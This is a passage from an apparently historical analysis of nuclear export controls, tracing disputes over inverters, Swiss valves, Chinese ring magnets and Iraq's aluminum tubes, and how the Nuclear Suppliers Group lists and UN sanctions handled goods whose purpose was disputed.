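British law did not require anyone to decide this. In July 1978 Frank Allaun, a Labour member of Parliament, asked whether the trade secretary, Edmund Dell, had approved the sale. Dell answered that he had not, and that the company would have needed a licence only if the goods had been subject to the Export of Goods (Control) Order 1970 (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 July 1978 vol 954 c787W*, 1978). His answer was legally sound, and it meant that a British exporter could ignore the treaty phrase until ministers wrote the item into domestic law.

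According to the press report, Emerson refused to give up its contract for 12 large inverters, worth £1.25 million. A letter summarised in *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) also questioned the case for a control. It pointed out that inverters have many industrial uses, so officials would have to make many decisions and would need information about each end use. Several other countries made inverters too, so a British refusal might only delay Pakistan while forcing companies to break contracts.

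The objection about other suppliers was a good one, but ministers decided to require a licence anyway and to refuse it for this order. *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes a plan for British diplomats to tell Pakistan that this was a general control on frequency changers (another name for inverters), without mentioning their specific suspicions for the time being. British law had also apparently fallen behind the NSG's list, which Britain had helped to write. *Pages 171-180 from FCO 372113* (2023) reports that officials had agreed to amend the export order so that its treatment of centrifuges matched the list.

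The inverter control took effect on November 9, 1978, more than seven months after the embassy's questions. It applied to any inverter with a multiphase output in a stated range of frequencies, whatever its destination. Britain had replaced the purpose test with a parameter test. The licensing officer could now tell from an inverter's output whether it was controlled, without knowing what Emerson's engineers had intended it for, and could then consider the buyer when deciding whether to grant the licence.

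The control came too late for part of the order. In July 1979, Allaun told Parliament that a third of it had already gone to Pakistan and that the rest was finished and still in the factory. Hansard records his question and the minister's reply in *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979).

In 1980 Emerson approached the Department of Energy about another possible order for Pakistan. *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) reports that the company said it had lost money on the earlier contract and was willing to supply the new one, though it understood how bad this might look if it became known. The department agreed to examine the technical details and the possible end use, though two years earlier it would have had nothing to examine.

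### What the other suppliers told Britain

Refusing Emerson a licence was of limited use if Pakistan could place the order elsewhere. In March 1978 the British already believed that an American and a West German company were competing for it. The Department of Industry drew up a list of countries that might take the order. A confidential note, summarised in *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), argued that Britain had to approach other governments both to prevent proliferation and to protect the British manufacturer's position. The telegram behind *Pages 25-31 from FCO 372113* (2023) gave the same two reasons. The same concern about fair competition had brought the suppliers together in Vienna in 1971, but they had left these goods off their list.

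According to a British speaking note summarised in *Pages 37-38 from FCO 372113* (2023), the suppliers had known about these "grey areas" since they began work on the list in 1975. They left such goods off because each seemed less significant individually and none was solely for nuclear use. In November 1978, Britain conceded that the list did not cover inverters, rather than arguing that they had always been "especially designed or prepared". It called this a potential loophole and asked other governments to close it.

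Britain based its case on the overall pattern of purchases. The State Department's November 1 cable, *UK Approach to Supplier Governments on Pakistan* (1978), relayed Britain's assessment that Pakistan's "piecemeal" purchases of inverters were directly related to building an enrichment plant. Three days later, Washington sent 12 governments its own warning, which was mainly about reprocessing.

The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, published the replies in *Electronic Briefing Book No. 352* (2011), a collection of declassified cables. Spain agreed to "block all loopholes". The Dutch foreign minister was cooperative but worried that developing countries would complain again that the treaty was discriminatory. In Bonn, a West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan intended to build weapons and feared headlines about a German and American nuclear boycott. He was also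 confident that West Germany's export controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use technology there.

Sweden's difficulty was closer to the one Britain had just had, since its officials worried about how to control exports that were not on the trigger list. Two weeks later it was still unclear whether Sweden would add inverters to its controls, according to US Embassy Stockholm's *UK Demarche on Pakistani Reprocessing Plant* (1978), and British diplomats suspected that Sweden wanted more specific information first. Japan replied that it could not currently control inverters but was considering international cooperation, according to *Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023). Some of these governments did not believe that there was a weapons programme and others lacked the legal power to act, but none seems to have defended selling inverters to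 such a programme.

The United States and Britain therefore had to persuade suppliers one case at a time. By August 1981 the United States had sent about 300 diplomatic protests over sales to Pakistan, and West Germany halted exports of inverters only after a series of them. Richard Williamson, an official at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, judged the campaign "relatively successful" on enrichment, because Pakistan had to make some equipment itself and lost time. That seems too favorable, at least for inverters. The National Security Archive's *Electronic Briefing Book No. 333* (2010) reports that the British acted too late to keep the technology from Pakistan, which soon learned to copy it.

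### Swiss valves and gas-handling equipment

The dispute with Switzerland was more clearly about the list's wording. Early in 1979 the British and Americans asked the Swiss government to stop VAT, a vacuum-valve maker, from selling valves to Pakistan. Von Arx, an official at the Swiss foreign ministry (then called the Federal Political Department), replied that the government had no legal basis to do so. *Page 18 from FCO 96949* (2023), a summary of a secret British telegram, records his reply.

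Von Arx explained that the NSG trigger list did not specify valves. The Swiss regulations, which reproduced the list, covered complete gas centrifuge assemblies but not their parts. The same was true of technology transfers. The government would try to talk VAT out of the sale but could do no more. Even if the suppliers expanded the list, Switzerland would need many months to amend its regulations.

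He also complained that when the suppliers were drawing up the list, Switzerland had suggested naming each component specific to making nuclear weapons, but Britain and the United States, among others, had rejected the idea. With such a list, he said, Switzerland could have blocked the sale they were now protesting.

The Swiss position is hard to dismiss as a cover for trade, because Switzerland had asked for more controls on parts, provided that the suppliers wrote them down. In 1977 it had also declared that it would accept only definitions of the treaty phrase that it had expressly approved. Switzerland was one of three Zangger Committee members that did not send the committee's 1974 letter to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Instead, according to the committee's history in a 1990 IAEA circular, it later undertook to follow the 1978 guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group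 (NSG). Switzerland had therefore approved the NSG list as its definition, and it applied that list as written.

Commercial interests were nevertheless involved. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Swiss newspaper *NZZ*, reports that VAT, Cora Engineering and several other Swiss and German companies did business worth millions with Pakistan. According to *NZZ*, they benefited because the authorities in both countries interpreted their dual-use rules very generously, reasoning that most of the components had mainly civilian uses.

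Washington gave its fullest reply in August 1980, in a paper for the American embassy in Bern to deliver to the Swiss government. The State Department's *Paper on Activities by Swiss Firms* (1980) reminded the Swiss that Cora had delivered a complete gas-handling installation to the enrichment plant and was providing equipment "specially designed and prepared" for it, which is almost the treaty's phrase, "especially designed or prepared". The paper added that governments with their own centrifuge programmes kept some of this equipment secret, but it did not discuss whether valves were on the list.

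Under the treaty's wording, the American argument seems strong for Cora, because a company that builds an installation for a particular enrichment plant can hardly call it general industrial equipment. The argument is weaker for VAT because many kinds of factories use vacuum valves, though the State Department described VAT's valves as "specially made", which suggests that the company had adapted them for the customer. Neither point affects von Arx's argument, which was that Swiss law gave his government nothing to enforce, not that the goods failed the treaty's standard.

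The American paper also mentioned 500 rotors, possibly for centrifuges, that an unidentified Swiss company had helped to provide in the spring of 1980. If he was right that the Swiss regulations covered only complete assemblies, they presumably would not have restricted the export of a centrifuge rotor either, even though it is about as clear an example of a purpose-built part as there is.

In October 1979 the Swiss government told Washington that it was taking steps to keep Swiss firms out of Pakistan's nuclear programmes, and VAT said that it had made its last delivery in September and would accept no more orders. The State Department still had reason to believe that Cora, and possibly VAT or people associated with it, had supplied valves as late as May 1980 and signed contracts worth several million dollars. Nuclear exports were also becoming a domestic issue in Switzerland. Escher (2025)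 notes in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik* that opponents of a heavy-water plant for Argentina formed an association against nuclear exports.

### The centrifuge clarification of 1984

Britain wanted the suppliers to list grey-area goods, but the NSG became inactive after publishing its guidelines in 1978 and did not resume work until 1991. Political interest also faded. When the American envoy Gerard Smith toured Europe in November 1979 to ask for a firmer line on Pakistan, he reported "little enthusiasm". A month later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington began to need Pakistan as an ally. *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig 2014) dates the decline of British and American efforts against the Pakistani programme to 1979 and 1980.

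In February 1984, the Zangger Committee added detail to its centrifuge entries. The evidence that the Pakistani purchases prompted this is circumstantial. In its own explanation, included in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, the committee cited only technological developments in centrifuge enrichment over the previous decade.

The amended list fits the earlier disputes fairly well. The consolidated version that the IAEA published in 1990 names rotors and other individual parts, whereas the Swiss had said that the list covered only complete assemblies. It also includes gas-handling systems for centrifuge plants, the type of equipment that Cora supplied, and frequency changers with exactly the output range in Britain's 1978 control. That range may have come from the British control, though the two sets of officials could have arrived at the same figures independently because they were describing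 the same technology.

The suppliers adopted a narrower rule than Britain's. Britain's control covered every inverter in the range, while the trigger-list entry covers only those especially designed or prepared for centrifuge motors and requires several other measured characteristics. An exporter in Emerson's position could still have argued that its design had nothing to do with centrifuges. The committee did not add valves for centrifuge plants until 2008, almost 30 years after von Arx explained why he could not stop VAT from selling them.

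### Chinese ring magnets

The 1984 changes also added an entry for magnetic bearings, which became important in the next dispute. In the mid-1990s the China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation, a state-owned trading company, sold about 5,000 ring magnets for only about $70,000 to the A. Q. Khan Research Laboratories, which ran Pakistan's enrichment plant. The sale became public in February 1996, when *The Washington Times* reported on American intelligence about it.

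China had joined the treaty in 1992, so Article III.2 applied to it. Pakistan had still not joined, and the enrichment plant was not under safeguards, so China had broken the treaty if the magnets were EDP. But China belonged to neither suppliers' group and had never accepted their trigger lists, so there was no agreed definition to hold it to.

The list would not have settled the matter anyway. The entry in the 1990 IAEA text covers "especially designed or prepared bearing assemblies" and describes the magnet in some detail, but as one part of an assembly that also has a housing. A defender of the sale could say that loose magnets are not bearing assemblies, and that manufacturers make ring magnets for loudspeakers and many other ordinary products. The opposite argument was that 5,000 magnets of a suitable type, sold to a centrifuge laboratory, had an obvious purpose even without the rest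 of the bearing.

The second argument is stronger if the treaty phrase determines what is controlled, and the first is stronger if the trigger list entry does. The Swiss dispute raised the same issue, but in this case the suppliers had already listed components, and the buyer had ordered a component of a component. The NSG's general note on component parts also leaves this issue unresolved.

Chinese officials said publicly that their nuclear cooperation with Pakistan was peaceful. The American administration had to decide whether to impose sanctions. American law required the government to cut off financing from the Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign customers buy American goods, for any country that had wilfully helped another acquire nuclear weapons. While it considered the case, the administration asked the bank to hold back new loans for China. American exporters had deals worth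 billions of dollars waiting, far more than the $70,000 that China had earned.

On May 10, 1996, the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions. Chinese leaders had said they did not know about the sale, and the department found no evidence that the Chinese government had wilfully assisted Pakistan's weapons programme. Because the outcome depended on what Chinese leaders knew, Washington could close the case without getting China to agree that the magnets were EDP.

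The next day China publicly promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards. In a case like this one, such a promise is more useful than an agreed definition of a bearing, because it depends on who receives the goods. It covers a loose magnet as well as a finished centrifuge, as long as the exporting government knows where the shipment is going and wants to stop it.

China issued nuclear export regulations in September 1997 and joined the Zangger Committee the following month. It had commercial as well as diplomatic reasons. Its 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States could not operate until the president certified China's conduct on proliferation, and American reactor manufacturers were keen to sell there. President Clinton certified it in January 1998.

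### Iraq and the dual-use list

Unlike Pakistan, Iraq had joined the treaty. It had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that it had been secretly working on enrichment, using imported machine tools, metals and electrical equipment.

In a 2026 IAEA circular describing its origins, the NSG says, without naming Iraq, that one party to the treaty had acquired dual-use items the guidelines did not cover and used them to build trigger-list items. A general-purpose machine tool is not "especially designed or prepared", so the trigger list did not apply to its sale. If the customer then used the tool to make a part that was on the list, the part itself was never exported, so no supplier government had a licence application to consider. The treaty still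 required Iraq to put the resulting nuclear activities under safeguards, but that depended on Iraq declaring them.

Engineering companies had a commercial interest in selling to Iraq, a rich customer. In Britain, ministers allowed the Coventry firm Matrix Churchill to export lathes to Iraq, and companies seeking licences could describe such machines as intended for general engineering. British intelligence had linked the firm's machines to Iraqi arms factories, mostly for conventional munitions. Customs officers later prosecuted three Matrix Churchill executives for misleading the government about the intended use. The trial collapsed in November 1992, after the former trade minister Alan Clark admitted in court that the government had known.

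"General engineering" accurately described what the lathes could do, so stretching the treaty phrase to cover them would not have worked. If a lathe counted as "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissionable material because one customer might use it that way, the words "especially designed" would be meaningless. The suppliers had accepted this before the Iraqi discoveries. In 1990 a committee of the treaty's review conference asked governments to coordinate their controls on goods "not identified in Article III.2" but still relevant to nuclear weapons, such as tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

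A broader reading would also have attached the wrong conditions to dual-use goods. No nuclear material passes through a lathe for inspectors to check, and a demand for wider safeguards would not have stopped Iraq, which had already accepted them. A car factory in a country outside the treaty, however, could have lost access to ordinary machine tools because its government refused nuclear inspections. The suppliers needed to be able to refuse suspicious buyers, whatever treaties their governments had signed, and allow other sales.

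The NSG created the dual-use list at its 1992 meeting in Warsaw and limited it to goods it considers "significant" and "controllable". Whether an exporter needs a licence depends mostly on the measured values in the list's entries. The government then looks at the buyer and the stated use to decide whether to grant one. Britain had handled inverters in essentially the same way in 1978, but the list covers many more goods and the main suppliers agreed to it.

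The same meeting dealt with Britain's other worry, that a refused order would go to a competitor. According to the IAEA circular, a government that refuses a dual-use export notifies the other members, and they do not approve the transfer without consulting it first. In 1978 Britain had to contact the other suppliers one by one and hope that they had the legal power to act. The memorandum governing the new arrangement was not public until a decision at the group's 1997 meeting, according to a paper from the group's seminar that year (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1997).

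The dual-use list now includes frequency changers and certain valves, so a government can control them without showing that anyone designed them for a centrifuge. A rule for AI hardware that relied on design purpose alone would leave the kind of gap these entries filled if buyers could train models on chips designed for something else.

A measured value has its own weakness, because goods can meet it and still have an innocent use, as Iraq's later orders for aluminum tubes would show. But the change gave governments the legal power that von Arx had lacked. In a more recent case, reported in swissinfo.ch's *Swiss block sale over concern about Pakistani nuclear programme*, Switzerland's economic affairs office refused to let a company export valves described in the order as being for ventilation systems. In the two decades after the Swiss law on dual-use goods took effect, the office turned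 down 330 export applications worth 159 million francs.

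## Were Iraq's aluminum tubes forbidden whatever they were for?

UN Security Council sanctions prohibited Iraq from buying the tubes, whatever they were for. Between 2000 and 2002, Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The American government later cited them as its main evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, because such tubes can be made into centrifuge rotors. Iraq said they were for rockets. Governments could lawfully stop the tubes without settling that dispute, although the trigger list alone would not have let them do so.

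### The order

In 2000 Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which managed arms production and procurement, secretly asked a Baghdad trader, Ahmed al Barak, to find 60,000 tubes. He was to receive about $15 a tube, or $900,000 in all. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, reconstructed the deal in *Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes* (2003), largely from interviews with two of the businessmen involved. Their accounts differ on small points, and one of them had lied to the other during the sale, but the outline is fairly reliable.

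The tubes were to be 900 mm long, with an outer diameter of 81 mm and walls 3.3 mm thick. The metal was 7075-T6, a very strong aluminum alloy hardened by heat treatment, and the buyers wanted it anodized, or given a protective oxide coating.

Barak passed the job to traders in Jordan. One was Bashir Ibrahim, an Iraqi who had worked with the commission for 20 years before leaving Iraq and who owned a trading company in Amman. He told Albright that he searched the internet for a manufacturer. A company in Bahrain could not extrude the alloy, and Russian companies wanted up to $37 a tube. Ibrahim settled on Garry Cordukes's Australian company, International Aluminum Supply, which had ownership ties to Kam Kiu, a Chinese factory near Hong Kong.

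Kam Kiu did not already make tubes 81 mm across. Cordukes sent 70 mm samples, but the buyers insisted on 81 mm and the factory agreed to make them. It then had trouble with the coating and had finished only about 2,000 tubes by May 2001.

American intelligence had learned of the order by March 2001. In April or early May an Australian defence official warned Cordukes that the tubes might go on from Jordan to Iraq for some military purpose. He asked for a sample but did not ask Cordukes to cancel the order, and Cordukes brought one or two tubes back from China. After hearing nothing more from any government, Kam Kiu shipped the finished tubes. The shipping document gives the date as May 26 and the port as Hong Kong.

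Two or three days after the container left the factory, a Chinese official telephoned the plant's director. The official said the United States had objected to the order because the tubes could serve "inappropriate purposes". The Chinese government asked the company to stop production but did not formally require it to, which Cordukes took as a way of avoiding liability for the company's losses. Kam Kiu stopped production anyway and held back the original bill of lading, which the buyers needed to claim the container.

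Two Chinese diplomats in Amman asked Ibrahim to send the tubes back, but he refused until he was paid. The Jordanian authorities seized the container that summer, and Kam Kiu never received its money. Officers from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) went with the Jordanians to the customs area, where some Iraqis were apparently waiting for the goods.

### Car parts from Canada

Cordukes apparently asked what the tubes were for only after the Chinese intervention. Ibrahim told him that somebody in Canada would machine them into flanges and pulleys for cars. Cordukes then received a more detailed letter from a firm called TE Canada International, signed by a Bob Abraham. In October 2003 Albright called Abraham's telephone number, and the man who answered admitted, when questioned, that he was Bashir Ibrahim.

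Cordukes says he was sceptical of the letter, and he had reason to be. Sending tubes from China to Canada by way of Jordan makes little commercial sense, and it is hard to see how anyone would cut a flange from a wall 3.3 mm thick. Ibrahim later acknowledged believing that the tubes were for rockets, but it is unclear whether he already thought so when he was buying them.

The cover story hid the tubes' destination as well as their use. On paper, a Jordanian company was buying Chinese aluminum for a Canadian one, with no mention of Iraq. The lie about the destination probably mattered more, because the strictest of the rules that applied to the tubes depended on their going to Iraq.

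### The trigger-list entry for rotor tubes

The trigger list's entry for rotor tubes combines the phrase "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) with several measurements. In the IAEA's text of October 1995, the tube must have a wall no more than 12 mm thick and a diameter between 75 and 400 mm, and it must be made of one of a few strong, light materials. Aluminum alloys qualify if they are capable of an ultimate tensile strength (the stress at which the metal breaks) of 460 megapascals (MPa) or more.

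Strength matters because the wall of a spinning tube has to hold itself together. For a thin wall, the stress is roughly:

stress = density × (speed of the wall)²

The list gives a wall speed of about 300 metres per second or more for enrichment centrifuges. At 300 metres per second, an aluminum wall with a density of 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre is under about 250 MPa of stress. An alloy that breaks at 460 MPa could in theory reach about 400 metres per second. The 7075-T6 alloy Iraq ordered typically breaks at around 570 MPa, so it was more than strong enough for these speeds.

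The table compares the order with this entry and with the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) dual-use entry for aluminum.

| Property | Iraq's order | Trigger-list rotor tube | Dual-use aluminum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | About 570 MPa | 460 MPa or more | 460 MPa or more |
| Diameter | 81 mm outside, 74.4 mm inside | 75 to 400 mm | Over 75 mm outside |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 12 mm or less | No limit |
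| Length | 900 mm | No limit | No limit |
| Purpose | Disputed | Especially designed or prepared as a rotor tube | Not part of the entry |

The tubes therefore met every number in the trigger-list entry, if the diameter it gives is the outside one. The entry does not specify which diameter it means, and the tubes' inside diameter is 0.6 mm too small. An exporter could have argued from this that the entry did not cover the tubes, but the outside diameter is the more natural reading.

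These figures very probably still applied in 2001. The suppliers' main changes after 1995 concerned reactors, fuel and uranium conversion. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2003) gives nuclear terrorism as the reason for that year's revision, which kept the EDP wording for enrichment equipment.

Since the numerical criteria did not exclude the tubes, whether they were forbidden depended on the EDP wording. In one sense they were plainly "especially" made, because Kam Kiu had to depart from its usual sizes to produce them. But the factory was following a specification that had come from Iraq through several traders, and it apparently did not know what the tubes were for. The engineers who had chosen the 81 mm diameter were in Baghdad, so a Chinese licensing officer could have read every drawing in the plant without learning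 the tubes' purpose.

Even proof that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges might not have settled whether they were forbidden. The IAEA told the Security Council in January 2003 that a manufacturer could modify such tubes for centrifuges, but that they were "not directly suitable". A tube that still needs cutting and thinning is arguably a blank rather than a rotor tube. If Iraq had done that work itself, the "preparing" would have happened after the export, as it did with the machine tools that Iraq bought in the 1980s. But suppliers have promised not to let buyers get around the list by ordering parts, and a supplier who knew about the plan could reasonably have treated unfinished rotors the same way.

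The trigger list would not have banned the sale outright even if the tubes had met the test, because Jordan and Iraq had accepted safeguards. A supplier government that suspected a weapons programme would have had to refuse the sale under the NSG's 1994 rule against sales that might contribute to proliferation.

### The dual-use entry

The NSG's dual-use entry for aluminum was much easier to apply. It covers tubes and solid cylinders with an outside diameter of more than 75 mm, made of alloy that can reach a tensile strength of 460 MPa. The order met both conditions. A government could check this from the alloy's designation and the tubes' diameter, without knowing anything about Iraq. A company that really made car pulleys would have needed a licence for the same tubes.

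China had not yet joined the NSG, but CIA analysts believed that Chinese export law also controlled the tubes. It is unclear whether anyone applied for a Chinese licence before the container left.

Purpose would have mattered again when an official decided whether to grant a licence, and Ibrahim's letter could have been useful then. An official with only the paperwork would have seen a Jordanian buyer, a Canadian manufacturer and an ordinary civilian product. A check on the Canadian firm might have exposed the fraud, but a better forgery might have passed, and the licence would then have been properly issued for tubes going to Iraq.

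### The Security Council's rules for Iraq

The Security Council's rules were stricter because they applied to one country that had hidden a nuclear weapons programme. Resolution 687, passed after the 1991 Gulf War, required the IAEA to find and dismantle that programme and then watch for its revival. Resolution 707 prohibited Iraq from any nuclear activity except the use of radioisotopes, according to an IAEA report carried by ReliefWeb. Even safeguarded enrichment for reactor fuel was therefore illegal in Iraq, so a promise of peaceful use could not have made a centrifuge acceptable.

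The Council-approved monitoring plan came with a list of nuclear-related goods, and from 1996 exporting governments had to notify the UN of sales of these goods to Iraq. The *Handbook for Notification of Exports to Iraq* sorts the nuclear goods into 12 categories and puts "industrial equipment and machine tools" in the same list as enrichment plants and reactors. Under this single list, unlike the NSG's two, the same rules applied whether or not an item had ordinary industrial uses.

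Aluminum tubing above a set strength was among the controlled goods. Albright explains that Iraq could have such tubes only if it imported them through the UN, used them for civilian or other permitted purposes, and let inspectors monitor them. Iraq had bought the tubes secretly through a trader, and failing the import condition was enough to make them forbidden. Albright concludes that Iraq could not import them "no matter what their purpose".

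Even an honest Iraqi factory owner would have struggled to meet the monitoring condition in 2001, because the weapons inspectors had left at the end of 1998. The rule also reversed the usual burden of proof. Iraq had to show, and keep showing, that its use was permitted, whereas an exporting government that relies on the EDP phrase has to establish that the item was made for nuclear use.

A second rule prohibited buying the tubes. In its January 2003 update, the IAEA described them as consistent with Iraq's efforts to copy an 81 mm rocket, but added that paragraph 24(a) of resolution 687 prohibited the purchase. That paragraph bars the supply of arms and their components to Iraq. The Council allowed Iraq to own short-range rockets but not to import parts for them. Iraq's best defence against the nuclear accusation, that the tubes were for rockets, therefore meant admitting that it had tried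 to break the arms embargo.

The arms embargo, unlike the rule on strong tubing, depended on purpose, since a tube for a car part is not a component of a weapon. Together, the two rules banned tubes for centrifuges and rockets, and also tubes for cars unless Iraq imported them through the UN.

A worldwide rule like this would be hard to defend. Aircraft makers use 7000-series aluminum, and rocket manufacturers in the United States and elsewhere use the same alloy that Iraq ordered. Few governments would ask the UN for permission each time one of their companies bought some. The strength threshold was workable for Iraq because the Council was restricting only one importer and was willing to accept harm to Iraq's civilian industry.

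### Stopping the shipment and accusing Iraq

To stop the container, governments only had to show that it held strong aluminum tubing and was going to Iraq. The alloy was easy to check once they had a sample. The destination was harder to establish because Jordanian traders were involved, but Albright reports that the negotiations ran over ordinary telephone, e-mail and fax lines, which intelligence agencies could probably monitor easily.

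The American agencies that disagreed about the tubes' purpose agreed that UN rules barred Iraq from importing them. In April 2001 the Department of Energy, which doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, pointed out that the rules would prohibit their delivery whatever the end use. That November the Defense Intelligence Agency's classified paper *Iraq* (2001), which considered centrifuges the likely purpose, stated without qualification that Iraq was trying to buy the tubes "in violation of UN Sanctions". It was more cautious about their purpose, saying that Iraq "could use" them for rotors and accepting that other uses were possible.

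The accusation that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme depended on what the tubes were for, which was still uncertain. According to the *Case Study* of Iraq by a presidential commission on intelligence, American agencies had seen no firm evidence of a restart by the end of 2000. Their judgment began to change after the discovery of Iraq's order for the tubes in March 2001. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' joint assessment, most of them judged that Iraq's pursuit of the tubes provided "compelling evidence" of a restart. The estimate also mentioned magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, but these were dual-use goods too, and the reports of Iraq's attempts to buy them did not directly show that they were for a nuclear programme.

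The illegality of the purchase could not show what the tubes were for. A government secretly buying rocket parts under an arms embargo has good reason to use middlemen and false letters, just as one buying centrifuge parts does. If anything, banning an item for every purpose makes secrecy weaker evidence of its intended use, because even a buyer with a fairly ordinary use has a reason to hide the purchase.

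In September 2002 a British government dossier said that the aluminum was subject to export controls because of its possible use in centrifuges, but that there was no definitive intelligence that it was destined for a nuclear programme. Presenting the dossier to Parliament the same day, Tony Blair mentioned the controls but, as Albright points out, left out the caveat. A listener could easily have taken the controls as evidence that Iraq meant to use the tubes in centrifuges, when they showed only that metal of that strength and size could be used that way.

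Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, treated the tubes' legality and their intended use as separate questions. On January 27, 2003, he told the Security Council that inspectors were still investigating the intended use but that the attempt to acquire the tubes was clearly prohibited, according to a United Nations summary. On March 7, he reported no indication that Iraq had sought them for centrifuges, according to another United Nations summary. The attempted purchase was still illegal, but the tubes no longer supported the claim that Iraq was enriching uranium again.

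## Why did experts disagree about what the aluminum tubes were for?

Experts disagreed mainly because they compared the tubes with different things. CIA analysts compared them with old centrifuge designs and found a partial match. Department of Energy analysts also compared them with a rocket that Iraq already made, and found an exact match. Both sides accepted that a workshop could turn such a tube into a centrifuge rotor, so tests on the metal could not show what Iraq wanted the tubes for.

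### How the agencies divided

The CIA took its position first. On April 10, 2001, soon after learning of the order, it told senior officials that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report on prewar intelligence. The CIA gave no technical reasons at that stage, and it conceded that aluminum would be a step backward from the steel centrifuges Iraq had worked on before the 1991 Gulf War. Its judgment came largely from one centrifuge analyst who, Albright reports, had worked in the American centrifuge programme until the government cancelled it in 1985.

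The Department of Energy, whose laboratories hold most of the government's centrifuge expertise, replied the next day that ordinary weapons were a more likely use. It admitted that it had not found an Iraqi weapon that the tubes precisely fitted, but within a month it found an 81 mm rocket made at the Nasser factory in Baghdad that did. Iraq had 160,000 similar tubes in 1989 and still had 66,737 in 1996. By August 2001 the department was calling use in centrifuges "credible but unlikely".

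The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center sided with the CIA. The center, which was expected to have expertise in rockets, thought the tubes would make poor rockets, and its opinion made the CIA more confident. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Department of Energy, as did the IAEA, whose inspectors had seen thousands of the tubes in Iraq during the 1990s.

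Albright's account needs some care because he took part in the public argument. He told a *New York Times* reporter about the dissent in September 2002, published criticism of the government's claims that month, and later helped the former head of Iraq's centrifuge programme to contact the CIA. Much of what he reports about motives and pressure comes from unnamed officials. But two official inquiries with access to classified files reached much the same conclusions as he did on the technical questions.

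### Dimensions

The tubes Iraq ordered were the same size, to a tenth of a millimetre, as those it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Its engineers had copied the rocket from the Medusa, an Italian model fired from helicopters, whose tube has the same diameters and is made of the same alloy. That tube is 868 mm long, and Iraqi workers cut their 900 mm tubes down to that length.

The table uses Senate Intelligence Committee figures to compare the ordered tubes with those rocket tubes and with the two centrifuges the CIA cited. The centrifuges are named after their designers, Jesse Beams and Gernot Zippe.

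| Property | Iraq's order | Rocket tubes declared in 1996 | Beams centrifuge | Closest Zippe centrifuge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | About 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 69.85 mm | 74.2 mm |
| Outside diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm |
| Wall | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 3.175 mm | 1 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminum | 7075-T6 aluminum | Duralumin, an older alloy | 2000-series aluminum |

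The October 2002 intelligence estimate included a similar table from the CIA, but without the column for the rocket tubes. A reader who saw only the centrifuges could reasonably think that Iraq's tubes closely resembled them. The tubes' length and wall thickness are close to those of the Beams centrifuge, and their inside diameter is close to that of the Zippe centrifuge, but no single centrifuge is close on all three measurements. When Department of Energy analysts asked which design Iraq was supposed to be following, the CIA's analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate.

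In July 2001 the CIA wrote that the tubes "match" Zippe's design. The Senate Intelligence Committee found this incorrect because the tubes were more than twice as long as Zippe's and their walls were more than three times as thick. The CIA argued that Zippe's published report did not specify the wall thickness and could allow as much as 2.8 mm. Department of Energy analysts asked Zippe, who told them that his walls were never thicker than 1 mm.

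The CIA's better argument was that a country under sanctions might settle for an inferior centrifuge that it understood. Before 1991 Iraq had depended on German engineers for its more advanced centrifuges, and the aluminum models were the only ones it had built without much outside help. The Department of Energy answered that Iraq still had the drawings for the better design, and that nobody, including Beams, had got the Beams machine past the pilot stage. Iraq would have needed at least 10,000 of the inferior machines to make enough material for one bomb a year.

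The presidential commission's 2005 *Case Study* treats whether the tubes suited centrifuges as a fairly close question, but finds that they clearly suited rockets. The Army's analysts had said the walls were too thick for a rocket, but Iraq's own rocket had walls of exactly that thickness. The two main analysts told the commission that they had not known the rocket's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001.

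### The alloy

Experts also disagreed about the metal. The agencies that thought the tubes were for centrifuges wrote in the estimate that 7075-T6 aluminum cost considerably more than other available materials, and that this suggested a special purpose. American military engineers who design rockets told the Senate Intelligence Committee that this was "not correct at all". High-strength aluminum is a common choice for cheap rockets because it is light, widely available and easy to work.

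The American 70 mm Mark 66 rocket uses 7075-T6 aluminum, as do Russian and Swiss models, so the alloy is normal for rockets. The Mark 66 is narrower than Iraq's rocket and has thinner walls, so it does not show that Iraq's tubes were the right size. The Army center judged the material unlikely for rocket use even while comparing Iraq's tubes with an American rocket made of the same alloy. It later conceded in writing that light rockets typically use the alloy.

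There was also some confusion about whether Iraq's older tubes were made of 7075-T6 aluminum, as Iraq had declared. The CIA's analyst told Senate staff that IAEA tests had found no high-strength aluminum among the tubes sampled at Nasser. The IAEA and the Department of Energy explained that those tests were on other tubes. Inspectors had not tested the 81 mm tubes in 1996 because Iraq had no reason to declare a restricted alloy, and put it under IAEA control, if it was using something else. The IAEA later tested them and confirmed the declaration, and Washington learned of the result in February 2003.

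### Tolerances and coating

The CIA had a stronger point about tolerances, the deviations from the stated size that a buyer will accept. Iraq wanted very small ones. The CIA argued that nobody would pay for such precision in a cheap rocket that exploded after one flight, whereas a rotor has to be almost perfectly even to spin at high speed.

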